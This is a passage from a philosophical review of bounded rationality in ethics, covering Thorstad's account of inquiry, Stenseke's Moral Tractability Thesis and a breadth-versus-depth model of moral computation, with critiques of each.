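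The philosopher David Thorstad gives a broader account of such choices in *Inquiry under Bounds* (2024). He follows Simon in asking how limited agents should think, as well as what they should conclude. Thorstad defends a consequentialist view of inquiry, on which the reasons for thinking in a certain way come from the good and bad consequences of doing so. A quick rule of thumb can then be rational even when a slower method would be more accurate. As with Bales's standard, this is an account of what makes a way of thinking rational, so it doesn't require the thinker to weigh those consequences first.

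### The Moral Tractability Thesis

Stenseke proposes a closer link between morality and computation. He starts from the tractable cognition thesis, set out by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij in 2008, which holds that a model of a human mental ability must be computationally tractable. If a model of how people recognise faces would take a brain centuries to run, the model is wrong, because people recognise faces in under a second. One version of the thesis defines "tractable" as computable in polynomial time. Van Rooij prefers fixed-parameter tractability, which allows computing time to grow explosively with some quantity that stays small in practice.

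Stenseke's Moral Tractability Thesis extends this to moral behaviour, moral problem-solving and moral thinking. He suggests four uses for it.

| Use | What the thesis is supposed to do |
|---|---|
| Testing theories | Show that a theory meant to guide action needs revising if the agent lacks the resources to follow it |
| Judging people | Help to tell whether somebody acted badly through incapacity or through wrongdoing |
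| Studying moral psychology | Rule out explanations that would require too much computation |
| Reconciling ideals with limits | Identify the guidance that leads to the best results an agent can achieve with its resources |

The psychological use has the firmest basis, because it applies van Rooij's thesis to one kind of thinking. She argues that if people succeed at a task, the task must be feasible. This argument is harder to apply to what people ought to do, because they may often fail to do it. If nobody has ever found the best way to distribute a charity's money, for example, we have no success from which to infer that finding it is feasible.

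Stenseke allows for this by limiting the first use to theories that aim to guide action. Bales could accept the thesis in that form and reply that he never meant his standard to be a procedure. The thesis therefore doesn't settle whether a standard has to be usable.

The second use is in judging responsibility. When somebody behaves badly, Stenseke suggests asking whether the task was fair for a reasonably competent person and whether some resource, such as time, memory or knowledge, was missing. If nothing was missing, that is a reason to hold the person responsible. These are good questions, but complexity classes do little to answer them. A dispatcher choosing the order in which an ambulance visits patients faces a problem that is NP-hard in general. With three patients there are six possible orders, and failing to compare them may be negligent, but with twelve there are about 479 million,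 and nobody could blame her for missing the best one. The complexity class is the same in both cases, so the excuse has to come from the number of patients and the time available.

Even a real incapacity only partly excuses an agent. The dispatcher with twelve patients may still be at fault if she sent the ambulance past a dying man to reach someone with a sprained ankle, because she could see the plan was bad without knowing the best one. And if she couldn't think because she was drunk, or because her employer had given her three people's work, somebody is responsible for that incapacity.

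The fourth use is close to bounded optimality. Stenseke suggests that some action-guiding theory leads to the highest moral value an agent can achieve with its resources. But "highest moral value" requires a standard for ranking results, and the agent may be unable to apply that standard to its own choices. The proposal therefore depends on the separation between standard and procedure that the first use seemed to undermine.

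Stenseke acknowledges other limits. A complexity analysis reveals little about a self-driving car's moral competence unless it is based on the car's actual capacities. His analysis also leaves out the emotions, relationships and institutions that people rely on, and it is an open question which problems people solve when they think morally.

### Moral breadth and moral depth

In *Bounded Morality* (2026), Kanwal, Tran and Mineault examine the demands of moral problems instead of the limits of agents. They measure these demands by breadth, which is how much of the moral world an agent represents separately, and depth, which is how far it follows the consequences. They argue that a finite agent has to trade one for the other.

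In their model, people and other morally relevant things are points in a network, and lines join those that affect each other. An agent can save effort by merging several points into one, but must then treat everything it has merged alike. Breadth, *b*, is the number of points plus the number of lines. Depth, *H*, is the number of steps the agent looks ahead. With a computing budget *B*, it can afford any combination for which

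α*b* + β*bH*ᵖ ≤ *B*,

where α, β and *p* are fixed numbers and *p* is at least 1. The first term is the cost of describing the situation and the second is the cost of simulating it. If α, β and *p* are all 1 and the budget is 1,000, an agent with a breadth of 10 can look 99 steps ahead. With a breadth of 100 it can look 9 steps ahead, and with a breadth of 500 only one.

Their worked example is a social network with two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links them. A moderator can sanction either the extremists alone or the extremists and the connector. Over two steps, sanctioning all three seems better, scoring −0.088 against −0.297 for sanctioning the extremists alone. By ten steps, resentment has built up and sanctioning all three scores worse, at −0.715 against −0.581. In the long run, it is worse by about 0.32. Too little breadth can lead to the same mistake, because a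 moderator who treats the connector and the extremists as one group can't sanction them separately, however far ahead she looks.

Kanwal and colleagues then describe ethical theories, in what they call caricatures, as different ways of allocating the computational budget. Utilitarians use it to consider many people, while contractualists, who ask whether each person could reasonably object, use it to think further ahead about a few. Virtue ethicists don't look ahead and rely on dispositions learned earlier. Two people with the same values could therefore disagree because one considered more people and the other thought further ahead.

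An agent with a fixed computing budget must obviously give up some of one thing to get more of another. How much it must give up is more informative, but that depends on the assumed formula for computation, which leaves out the search for the best plan. Kanwal and colleagues acknowledge that this search can grow exponentially, but they set it aside to isolate the trade-off. With three possible actions at each step, looking 9 steps ahead means comparing 19,683 sequences, and looking 99 steps ahead means comparing more than 10^47. An agent that has to check them all must triple its budget to look one step further. The formula therefore greatly underestimates the computation needed to look far ahead in the cases that made planning intractable in the first place. It can also overestimate the computation needed. An agent can represent a million people in identical situations as one without losing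 anything, and if a process settles into a steady state, looking further ahead takes almost no extra computation.

The model also understates the disadvantages of merging. A merged plan's score depends on what would really happen to every individual, but the agent's computation includes only simulating the merged network. A real agent would have to forecast outcomes from the merged network, and those forecasts could be wrong.

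A more basic problem is that the model defines the "true" value of a plan as a discounted sum of welfare, which makes all the ethical theories ways of approximating a consequentialist goal. Someone who thinks it is wrong to punish an innocent person, however much welfare that would produce, rejects this sum as the measure of what is right, and more computing power wouldn't change her mind.

The proposal would be more convincing as psychology, where researchers could test it. They could give participants a fixed time to decide, vary the number of people affected, and record how many steps of consequences the participants mention. If the formula is right, doubling the number of separate people and relationships should reduce the number of steps by a predictable amount. If participants instead group the added people together and look just as far ahead, the trade-off is weaker than the formula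 implies.
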